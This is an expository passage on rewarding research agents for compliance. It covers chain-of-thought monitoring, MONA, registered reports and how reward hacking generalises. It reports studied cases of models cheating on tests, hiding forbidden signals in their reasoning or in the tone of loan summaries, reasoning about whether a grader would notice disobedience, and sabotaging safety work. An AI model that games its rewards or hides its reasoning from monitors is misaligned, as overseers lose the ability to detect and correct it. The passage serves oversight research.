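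When the agent was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more and stated its intentions openly. By the middle of training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case of cheating. In a second run, the agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. This is the strict condition, $O \times C$, with $C$ taken from the chain of thought.

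The second agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The agent's reasoning read like ordinary work on the problem and gave no sign that it was about to cheat.

At first, the agent trained against the monitor wrote more genuine solutions than the ordinary agent and cheated no more. To make the comparison fairer, the team also gave the ordinary agent up to 32 tries at a task and kept the first one the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among accepted solutions rose quickly for the agent trained against the monitor but stayed low for the ordinary agent. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the ordinary agent's tries, so filtering left it with no accepted solution.

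Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had a separate test for cheating. With such a test, they note, a developer could stop training early and keep the benefit, but more complicated tasks may not have one. They suggest leaving the chain of thought unrestricted and accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model whose reasoning is still useful to a monitor. This complicates the older view, which OpenAI itself promoted in 2023, that process supervision is the safer kind of training.

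The second experiment shows that a sign of misconduct can disappear from an agent's reasoning much faster than the misconduct itself. It doesn't show how much a full compliance check would miss. The monitor never saw the agent's actions, and a judge that compared the test files before and after would have caught this cheating without reading any reasoning. More complex cheating might also be hard to do without writing about it.

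### How much pressure it takes

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems that it could cheat on. They measured how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, rather than asking a judge about the reasoning, because the main way to cheat requires no working out. The model lost reward for settling early. In all six runs with this kind of penalty, the median score on this measure ended at zero, which a developer would probably take for success, but the model still cheated on 9% to 94% of attempts, depending on the run. Three of the runs differed only in their random seeds, and their cheating rates ranged from 16% to 94%.

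Six runs of a small model aren't enough to establish how often such a penalty will work. Some runs had much less cheating than the run without a penalty, where it reached 98%. But a developer couldn't tell from the score which kind of run had occurred, and Zhou and Tao conclude that a separate check on behaviour is necessary.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) disputes the idea that pressure must lead to concealment. It proposes rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output. Let $X$ be the task, $Z$ the reasoning and $O$ the output, and let $Y$ be some property of the output, such as whether it breaks a rule. The information that the reasoning gives about the output then has two parts:

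$$I(O;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z\mid X) + I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

A monitor looking for violations needs the first part, but the reward depends on the total, so a model could also earn it by describing harmless details more fully. The paper acknowledges that a higher total doesn't guarantee better monitoring of any particular property. Its argument assumes that training adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any. That seems doubtful for a consent rule, since an agent that benefits from using forbidden records has a reason to remove that information.

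### When the judge never sees the reasoning

A developer can hide the chain of thought from the judge and reward only outputs and actions. But the same model produces the chain of thought and the outputs, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can affect the chain of thought even when no reward depends on it directly.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with deliberately wrong rewards that ignored the reasoning. They gave three models three tasks: answering within a word limit, where the reward favoured answers over the limit; dividing a score between two equally good responses, where it favoured responses by Gemini; and writing code that passes every test, where it favoured code that failed some. Models trained on these rewards did what the reward favoured at least 93% of the time in the first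 two tasks and 59% in the third.

A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these attempts. In the first task, for instance, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of the attempt.

This result is much worse than in Baker's experiment, where the agent trained without pressure on its reasoning wrote openly about cheating. The tasks may explain the difference, because changing a set of tests takes several deliberate steps, while a model can write too much or favour one company's responses without thinking about it. Yet Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer, so monitoring may be less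 reliable on tasks that require planning than this explanation suggests.

In the marker search, a plain outcome reward is faulty in this sense because it gives credit for markers found in forbidden records. An agent trained on it might write sensibly about consent in every attempt and then query all the records anyway. A better check on actions removes some of the reward for acting against the written reasoning, so it also helps keep the two consistent.

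Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy that does not use a judge to assess the reasoning. A language model compared attempts with high and low rewards and wrote a short description of what the reward seemed to favour. The team then trained the original model again, adding this description to the prompt in half of the attempts. The updates taught the model to write the same reasoning without the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of the attempts that exploited the reward, but the share of attempts that exploited it fell only from 87% to 79%. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, particularly in the scoring task.

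### Judges that saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their judges had accidentally seen chains of thought during training. OpenAI found its cases by running a new detection system on earlier training runs. Redwood Research, whose staff saw a draft of OpenAI's account, assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected judge had scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

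According to the review, OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared the scores of judges that could see the reasoning with the scores of judges that couldn't, and found no measurable difference. Second, it tracked a general score for monitorability, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. Third, it ran experiments that rewarded particular features of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, to see how much training it takes to change them. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

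Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, and wrote that the tests removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The tests make a large, general effect improbable but can't exclude a narrow one. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the judge marked it down only in those cases. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The comparison of judges could miss a disagreement of 1%, so it would certainly miss this, and the general score might not change either. But the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, because training runs at this scale are so large that a tiny fraction of one may be larger than most entire published experiments.

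The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such statements. Even if they did, their reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, and developers would mainly have lost early evidence of bad goals. The review also depends on trust in OpenAI, which did not publish all the evidence behind it, so a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

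A research agent could stop making rare admissions in the same way. It might write, once in a thousand attempts, that it is presenting a plan it wrote late as one it wrote early. If a judge punished those admissions, they could disappear while every general measure of monitorability stayed the same.

Anthropic's error affected a larger share of training, exposing the reasoning to the judges in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists a smaller, earlier error with Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication about Opus 4, and argues that the earlier error should have led Anthropic to change its procedures. The percentages don't measure damage, which depends on how much the reasoning affected the judges' scores, if at all.

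The review of OpenAI's case also warns against focusing too much on such accidents. Rewarding a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, and a model trained on text from an earlier model can inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Either effect could matter more than a judge that saw 1.5% of trajectories.

### Separate readers for rewards and monitoring

In reinforcement learning guidelines published on September 29, 2026, OpenAI recommended that automated judges not see the chain of thought. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports this along with the advice on tamper-proof transcripts.

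OpenAI uses the reasoning for monitoring instead. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring system that the company presented a month later. During OpenAI's most advanced training runs, a reviewing model examines each agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of every turn. If something looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

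Outsiders have checked little of this so far. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in an earlier version of the monitoring system but had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research has agreed to assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

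Hiding the reasoning from judges also can't guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note similar concerns at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want developers to publish regular measurements, and found that none of the three companies reports all five indicators they propose.

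### A laboratory record for the judge

The developer of a research agent can apply the same separation. The judge sets the reward based on the agent's actions, its data and a laboratory record that the agent has to keep. The chain of thought goes only to a monitor, whose findings don't affect the reward. Baker's team mention the related option of applying process supervision to only part of the reasoning, but they did not test it.

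In the marker search, the record would contain the analysis plan, any changes to it, every analysis, and a rule for each exclusion of patients. The judge could then assess some questions of honesty without knowing the agent's intentions. Suppose the agent records that it dropped the twenty patients because their samples fell below a quality threshold. The judge can apply that threshold to every patient. If it would exclude 35 patients, but the agent dropped only the twenty who weakened the result, the agent has broken its own rule and loses the reward.

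Some violations will still go unpunished. As with a late plan, an agent that remembers earlier outcomes could choose a quality threshold that removes the patients it wants to exclude, and then apply it to everyone. The agent's written reasoning might be the only evidence of its motive.

Baker's detection rates give a rough estimate of how much reading the reasoning would change the agent's incentives. With the success rates used above and no false alarms, following the rules earns 0.20 on average. A violation earns 0.24 if the check catches 60% of violations, the rate from actions alone, and 0.03 if it catches 95%, the rate with the reasoning. Reading the reasoning would therefore deter violations that would otherwise be rewarded, but only at first. Once the agent stopped mentioning its violations, the judge would have only the actions to go on, and the monitor would lose its evidence too.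 A penalty of about 0.07 for each violation caught through its actions would deter violations here without putting direct pressure on the reasoning.

The developer can still act on what the monitor finds. If the reasoning shows that the agent remembers earlier outcomes, the developer can clear its memory between attempts or stop the run. A person can also refuse to publish a marker from a suspicious attempt, much as Baker's team filtered finished solutions. But the developer shouldn't simply delete flagged attempts from the training data. In the illustration at the start of this section, that would have the same effect as giving them no reward, because the model would again imitate only the violations it hadn't mentioned. Even repairing the environment favours violations the monitor can't see, because nobody repairs the flaws that allow them. Baker and colleagues expected this pressure to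 be very slight and found no evidence of harm from it.

The agent can also write the required record to please the judge. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the deception seen most often in deployed models was simple, such as pretending to have finished a task. The writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist* invented experiments when a reviewer asked for more. Rewarding thoughtful remarks about consent in the record would produce more of them, just as rewarding them in the chain of thought would.

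The record is easier to defend because the developer decides what goes into it. The judge can give credit only for entries it can compare with the logs, and treat a false entry as a violation. It can check a date, a threshold or a list of analyses this way, but not a statement of motive, so the agent should earn nothing for making one. The agent will choose its words for the judge, but this does little harm if the wording doesn't affect the score.

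If an agent writes in its record that it excluded samples because they were spoiled, but writes in its reasoning that the result was inconvenient, a monitor that compares the two has found a possible lie that neither text would reveal alone. The comparison is useful only while the agent has not been rewarded for making the two agree. Since the same model writes both, training it to produce a polished record may gradually make its reasoning more polished too. Auditors could check for this by planting attempts where they already know the real reason for an exclusion and measuring how often the reasoning still includes it.

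## Rewarding approved steps and ignoring the result

A conditional reward still depends on results, so an agent gains from any violation that helps it succeed and goes undetected. A developer could remove that gain by not rewarding success at all. Instead, an overseer (a person, a model or both) would consider where each step is likely to lead and reward it for being sensible and permitted, regardless of what happened afterwards.

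In the earlier illustration, the system earned more reward on average for violations than for compliance (0.234 versus 0.166) because violations succeeded three times as often. If the reward depends only on passing the check, the system earns an average of 0.83 for compliance and 0.39 for a violation, no matter how much the violation would have improved its chance of success.

But an overseer that judged only whether steps were permitted would give full marks to an agent that did nothing useful, so it also has to judge usefulness. This can lead it to reward violations again. Suppose it predicts both success rates correctly, gives more approval to steps that make success more likely, and misses as many violations as the check does. Violations would then earn 0.234 again. Ignoring results therefore removes the reward only for benefits the overseer did not foresee.

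### The case for judging steps in advance

In *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought made an early case for supervising the process. They observe that people often trust work before seeing any results from it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, a careful reader trusts a literature review because the reviewer asked a clear question, searched for studies, excluded the badly designed ones and combined the rest.

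Ought describes process-based systems as ones that divide a task into parts people can understand, with the reasoning in each part supervised. It gives two reasons to prefer them. Some important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades, have no outcome data to train on. Where outcome data do exist, a capable system will eventually learn to game the measure.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also admit that developers face pressure to train systems on results instead. A developer can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

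### Why inspecting each step is not enough

An agent can learn to exploit later inspections even if its overseer inspects every step. Suppose that in the marker search the agent first tidies the patient table and then selects patients. While tidying, it can keep the column that records consent or drop it as clutter. The overseer slightly prefers the complete table. At the next step, the overseer prefers a large study to a small one, and without the column it can't see that the large study includes patients who never consented.

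| | Approval for tidying | Approval for selecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the column, use permitted records | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Drop the column, use all records | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the rewards that follow, so it teaches the agent to drop the column. If each step earned only its own approval, keeping the column would earn 0.8 and dropping it 0.7, so the agent would learn to keep it. At the next step, the overseer would see the consent status and could reject the forbidden records.

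Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the sum covers all the steps still to come. MONA favours

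$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted because it leaves out the sum. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Approval must not depend on a step's actual result. This excludes labels like Math-Shepherd's, which measure how often a step leads to a correct answer.

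Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive at any step to influence later situations or later rewards, but it still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is. They therefore distinguish multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that are not enough on their own, from single-step reward hacking. Dropping the column and then using all the records is a multi-step hack. Querying forbidden records without the overseer noticing is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address.

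The protection comes from what training reinforces, so it does not depend on whether the agent's written plans match its real reasoning.

### What the agents learned

Farquhar's team compared the two methods in three settings. Both agents in each pair received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. In the two settings with language models, the last step was still rewarded for its result. The experiments therefore test the effect of a short horizon and don't show what happens when a developer stops rewarding results entirely.

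The loan experiment is closest to research ethics, because breaking the rule improved the result. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised a loan application under a rule to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A second model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.4.

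The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, with penalties close to zero. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound but wrote that an English teacher's identical finances left "very little disposable income". When the team switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch made almost no difference.

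In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the original model already avoided mentioning nationality, which steered training towards a hidden signal. So a developer can't assume that an agent will break rules openly just because nobody punishes it for doing so.

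In the second setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower in training but did better on separate tests that neither agent had written. The setting is somewhat artificial because the team had told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training.

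The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the attempt ended when the camera detected this. But the agent could block the camera with a box, push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for this setting.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box |
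|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published result using data that Farquhar's team released, not new training. The third row comes from Heath's own experiment, in which the agent received approval from two simple classifiers instead of approval computed from an ideal policy. One classifier predicted the intended behaviour and the other predicted cheating. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. Most of the new runs used a single random seed, and Heath did not repeat the language-model experiments.

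MONA can also remove bad behavior that a policy already has. Farquhar's team started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and with MONA training it learned to push in one box instead. A developer might therefore be able to use the method on a research agent that has already learned shortcuts from outcome rewards.

### Letting the results back in

In the loan experiment, Farquhar's team tried to make the overseer more accurate by showing it what each step led to. A copy of the model that training did not change read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, and the cheating returned.

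They rank five ways for an overseer to produce approval, from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself after the agent's step. In the second, it judges how useful the step would be to the agent, without seeing what follows. In the third, it hands the prediction to a stronger forecaster, and in the fourth, it plays out the rest of the task in a simulator. In the fifth, it watches the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases.

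A stronger forecaster can predict that a trick will work without revealing the trick to the overseer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the signal hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet that the agent would score well, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. In the marker search, a forecasting model trained on many studies might rate a patient selection highly because similar selections tend to produce markers, without representing the reason, which is that they include people who never consented.

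### Whether the agent can outdo its overseer

An agent that learns only from approval may be a poor researcher. Late in a project, it has a lot of information about the data that the overseer hasn't had time to learn. Suppose it proposes remeasuring forty blood samples because the machine may be faulty. The overseer has to recognise that this is better than a hundred other reasonable-sounding proposals, and may need to redo much of the analysis to see why. Steps taken mainly to find something out are particularly hard to judge, because their value depends on what they reveal.

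Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is usually easier than producing and carrying it out. Suppose an overseer writes an excellent analysis plan only one time in five but can always recognise an excellent plan. If a model that is equally good at planning writes eight independent plans, at least one will be excellent 83% of the time. Training can then teach the model to write that kind of plan first.

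They also prove a version of this. If the approval for each step equals the overseer's true chance of success after it, an agent that always takes the highest-rated step does at least as well as the overseer would. For example, the overseer might habitually take a step that leaves a 50% chance of success, but would rate a different step at 60% if someone proposed it. The proof assumes that the ratings are accurate and the training is perfect. It also defines success by the task's reward, which does not measure whether the work was ethical.

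Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, that the agent still has every incentive to make its current step look good. A commenter asked whether training would just produce actions that please the judge and achieve nothing. One reply was that a fairly weak agent would more likely become inefficient than useless, and that the overseer should see the immediate effect of each action. For a research agent, that might mean seeing whether a script ran. But if the script's output includes the significance of a marker, the developer has to hide that part from the overseer, or the result will influence the reward.

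One reason to worry about rewarding approved steps and ignoring the result is the policy that learned to answer every mathematics problem with one harmless sentence. The hack took a single step, so a shorter horizon would not have prevented it, but a conditional reward would have.

Step size also matters, because an agent can coordinate several decisions within one script even if training hasn't taught it to plan ahead. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer has to judge more of them. Developers can also count rewards over a few steps instead of one. In the grid experiment, this helped when the approval was noisy, but counting rewards over more steps eventually brought the cheating back.

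MONA does not guarantee that the work follows the guidelines, even with good steps and a good overseer. Steps that each look fine may still add up to a violation, as with the ten scripts that each correct only for their own tests. The agent isn't rewarded for planning such a sequence, but it can still produce one by accident. A model may also have long-term goals from other sources that its short-sighted training does not remove.

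The paper advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because their risks were limited and the method can lower performance. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that argument for agents with access to real computer systems.

### Approval before results in human research

Human research already has institutions that judge a study before anyone knows the results. An ethics committee approves the plan and receives no reward if the hypothesis turns out to be true. Some journals also publish registered reports, for which reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data. The journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

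*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. A gap this large suggests that many negative results normally go unpublished or turn into positive ones before publication. The study can't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers choose which format to use and many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate doubtful findings.

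In the notation used earlier, an ordinary journal that checks its papers well rewards something like $O \times C$, and a registered report rewards $C$ alone. Under a registered report, an honest study gets the same reward whether or not it finds a marker, so compliant failures are rewarded too. The comparison with MONA is loose, because the journal judges a whole plan at once and checks afterwards that the researchers kept to it. The researchers may also want a positive result to help their careers, whereas a reward based only on approval gives an agent no reason to want one.

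Heath warns that an overseer that rewards only compliance with a registered plan may be too restrictive to allow any discovery. Registered reports partly avoid this by allowing additional analyses that are labelled as exploratory. Step-by-step approval is more flexible still. If the agent notices an odd pattern halfway through the marker search, it can propose a follow-up in new patients, and the overseer can approve it on its merits. The overseer should be stricter about proposals to change the definition of response once the outcomes are known, and it would judge them more fairly if it couldn't see which definition gives a significant result.

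### Choosing between the two rewards

| | Conditional reward | Approval of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that pay | Those that raise success enough to outweigh the risk of a flag | Those the overseer mistakes for good steps |
| What the overseer must judge | Whether a successful attempt followed the rules | Whether every step is permitted and promising |
| Unexpected methods | Rewarded if they work and break no rule | Rewarded only if the overseer sees their promise |
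| Need for foresight | Low, because the result shows what worked | High, because the agent learns only what the overseer can appreciate |

Approving every step could take much more review time than a conditional reward. For 360 attempts, as in one of Ma's training runs, a conditional reward would take 36 hours of review if a fifth of the attempts succeeded and each success took half an hour to check. Approving every step would take up to 300 hours, at up to ten steps per attempt and five minutes per step. With either method, a developer would probably train a model to do most of the judging. Heath's third row shows how much performance an agent can lose when the approval is poor or the training is too short.

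MONA limits the methods an agent can discover more than the findings it can make. An overseer can approve a plan to test a hundred proteins without guessing which one will matter, so the agent can still find a marker nobody expected. It would find it harder to learn a strange but effective statistical method. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

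For the consent rule, approval helps only if the overseer can tell which patients have agreed. If the overseer has the hospital's consent register, a conditional reward checked against the same register would catch the violation too. Step-by-step approval has a clearer advantage when the agent could tamper with what the overseer sees later, or gain reward from something nobody thought to forbid. For example, an agent that connects to the server holding the evaluation data gains nothing from the answers it finds there unless the overseer thought the connection was a good idea.

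A developer could also combine the two, much as the loan experiment did. The agent would earn only approval for its selection of patients. It would earn a reward for the later analysis if the marker held up in new patients, but none of that reward would count towards the selection. The agent would then get no extra reward for the selection step by adding forbidden records, and it could still learn from results which statistical methods work. The analysis would need its own compliance check, because the agent could still raise its chance of a reward by skipping the correction for multiple tests.

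## Whether compliance learned in training carries over to new situations

After training, a research agent will work with unfamiliar data, systems and rules, often with nobody checking each attempt. Its behavior will then depend on what it learned from the reward, which training scores alone can't show.

### Three policies with the same score

An agent that earns the conditional reward in the marker search may have learned to follow the guidelines, so that it looks for valid consent wherever a hospital records it. It may instead have learned only to pass the listed checks, for instance by comparing patient numbers with the consent register, or to comply only when it expects a check.

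All three policies take the same actions if every training attempt goes through the check and every training hospital has a register. They can then earn identical rewards, so training does not favour one over another. To tell them apart, a developer has to test the agent in situations where the policies would act differently.

| What the agent learned | A new hospital records consent in scanned letters | The agent believes nobody will check which records it uses |
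|---|---|---|
| To follow the guidelines | Reads the letters | Complies |
| To pass the listed checks | Finds no register and uses every record | Complies out of habit |
| To comply when it expects a check | Reads the letters if it thinks an auditor will | Uses forbidden records |

A real agent may well have learned a mixture. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a simple case of an agent learning the wrong lesson. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

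An agent that complies only when it expects a check may comply only if it thinks a check is fairly likely. Suppose the success rates (20% for compliant attempts, 60% for violating ones) and the check's error rates are the same as in the earlier illustration, and each flag carries a penalty of 0.5. If the agent puts the chance of a check at $b$, its expected reward is $0.2 - 0.119b$ for complying and $0.6 - 0.671b$ for violating. An agent that maximized expected reward would comply only if $b$ was above about 0.72.

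A developer could make some training attempts look unmonitored but check them anyway. This would usefully teach the agent to expect checks in more places, but the developer could no longer use such attempts to see what the agent does when it expects no checks.

### Bad habits that spread

If a compliance check misses some violations, training may teach the agent other kinds of misbehaviour as well as those violations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises a study of this effect by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025. MacDiarmid's team first trained models on text containing facts about reward hacks, then put them through reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable rewards. The models reliably learned to exploit the rewards. At about the same point in training,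 they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work.

The timing suggests that learning to hack caused the wider change. But the models had read about the hacks beforehand, so the study is better evidence of what can happen once a model hacks than of how often models will discover hacks by themselves. Anthropic had earlier studied in a controlled setting how following the letter but not the spirit of training can develop into more worrying behaviour.

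MacDiarmid's team reduced the spread with a form of inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model to misbehave during training. Models trained this way are less likely to misbehave once the instruction is removed. One plausible reason is that a hack the prompt allows is not disobedience, so the model doesn't learn to disobey.

This remedy doesn't suit a conditional reward well, because a prompt that allowed the agent to use forbidden records would suspend the rule that the agent is supposed to learn from the reward. It makes more sense for known flaws in how results are tested, such as a scorer that accepts a marker without replication.

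Bad habits learned in training spread further in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 types that were not in the training data. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A developer who tested only one of these two models would have got a misleading idea of how far the habit spreads.

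### Good habits that spread

In June 2026 OpenAI reported the opposite effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations, each of which put one trait under pressure in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which the training program used to set the reward.

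These conversations replaced 5% of the ordinary reinforcement learning data. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The team then used tests that others had mostly built for other purposes, and varied what the 5% contained.

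| What the 5% contained | What the team tested | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all twelve domains | 53 independent evaluations | Better on 44 |
| The same, without health and science | Health and mental health | Similar gains to the full version |
| Health conversations only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17 |
| All twelve domains, but with a reward for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gains |

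In the first experiment, the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The conversations in the last row of the table were the same as in the first, so the improvement came from rewarding good conduct in difficult ethical situations, and practice with them was not enough.

The health-only model is the clearest case of transfer. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Its score for avoiding deception in its chain of thought rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its gain on a general test of misalignment was small enough to be due to chance.

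One test conversation resembles a problem in research. A student had lost the measurements from an enzyme experiment and wanted an honest report that wouldn't ruin the grade. The baseline model suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative. The trained model advised the student to hand in an incomplete report with no invented numbers and to offer to repeat the measurements.

Jagadeesh's team checked whether the trained model's better results had other explanations, such as more frequent refusals. The trained model refused in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when the team compared only responses in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The trained model also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics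 and programming.

The model may have learned to recognise tests, and this is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, and the trained model was better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. The average improvement on the other 37 must then have been about 11.5 points. The model could have produced this gap by behaving better when it noticed a test, but the gap could also arise because the two groups of evaluations measure different things.

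The training also partly protected the model against later attempts to make it behave badly. When the models were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Later training on bad medical advice also affected the trained model less than it affected a model that had no reinforcement learning. That comparison can't show whether the protection came from the beneficial traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

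For a research agent, the results are encouraging but indirect. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded responses in conversations, not long sequences of actions, although the trained model was also less deceptive when using tools, which the new data did not cover. More importantly, the main experiment used all fifteen traits in training. They acknowledge that a test of deception in reasoning and a test of reward hacking may both depend on the same honesty that the training rewarded. Rewarding honesty might also improve reporting in the marker search. But a generally honest model may not know the facts and rules that determine whether a patient's consent covers a drug company's study.

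### Models that reason about the grader

Some models write about how they will be scored. In March 2026 OpenAI called this metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. A model can do this in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader will reward.

OpenAI studied a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. During this training, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never did so in capability tests, but broader reasoning about grading, called metagaming, increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

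In one attempt, the model had instructions not to use code. In its written reasoning, it considered whether anyone could tell if it disobeyed, and concluded that it had better obey because its use of the code tool would be visible. A compliance check would have passed this attempt despite that reasoning.

Metagaming differs from the broad misbehaviour that Anthropic found. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on the o3 model and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking had been rare during this part of o3's training, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

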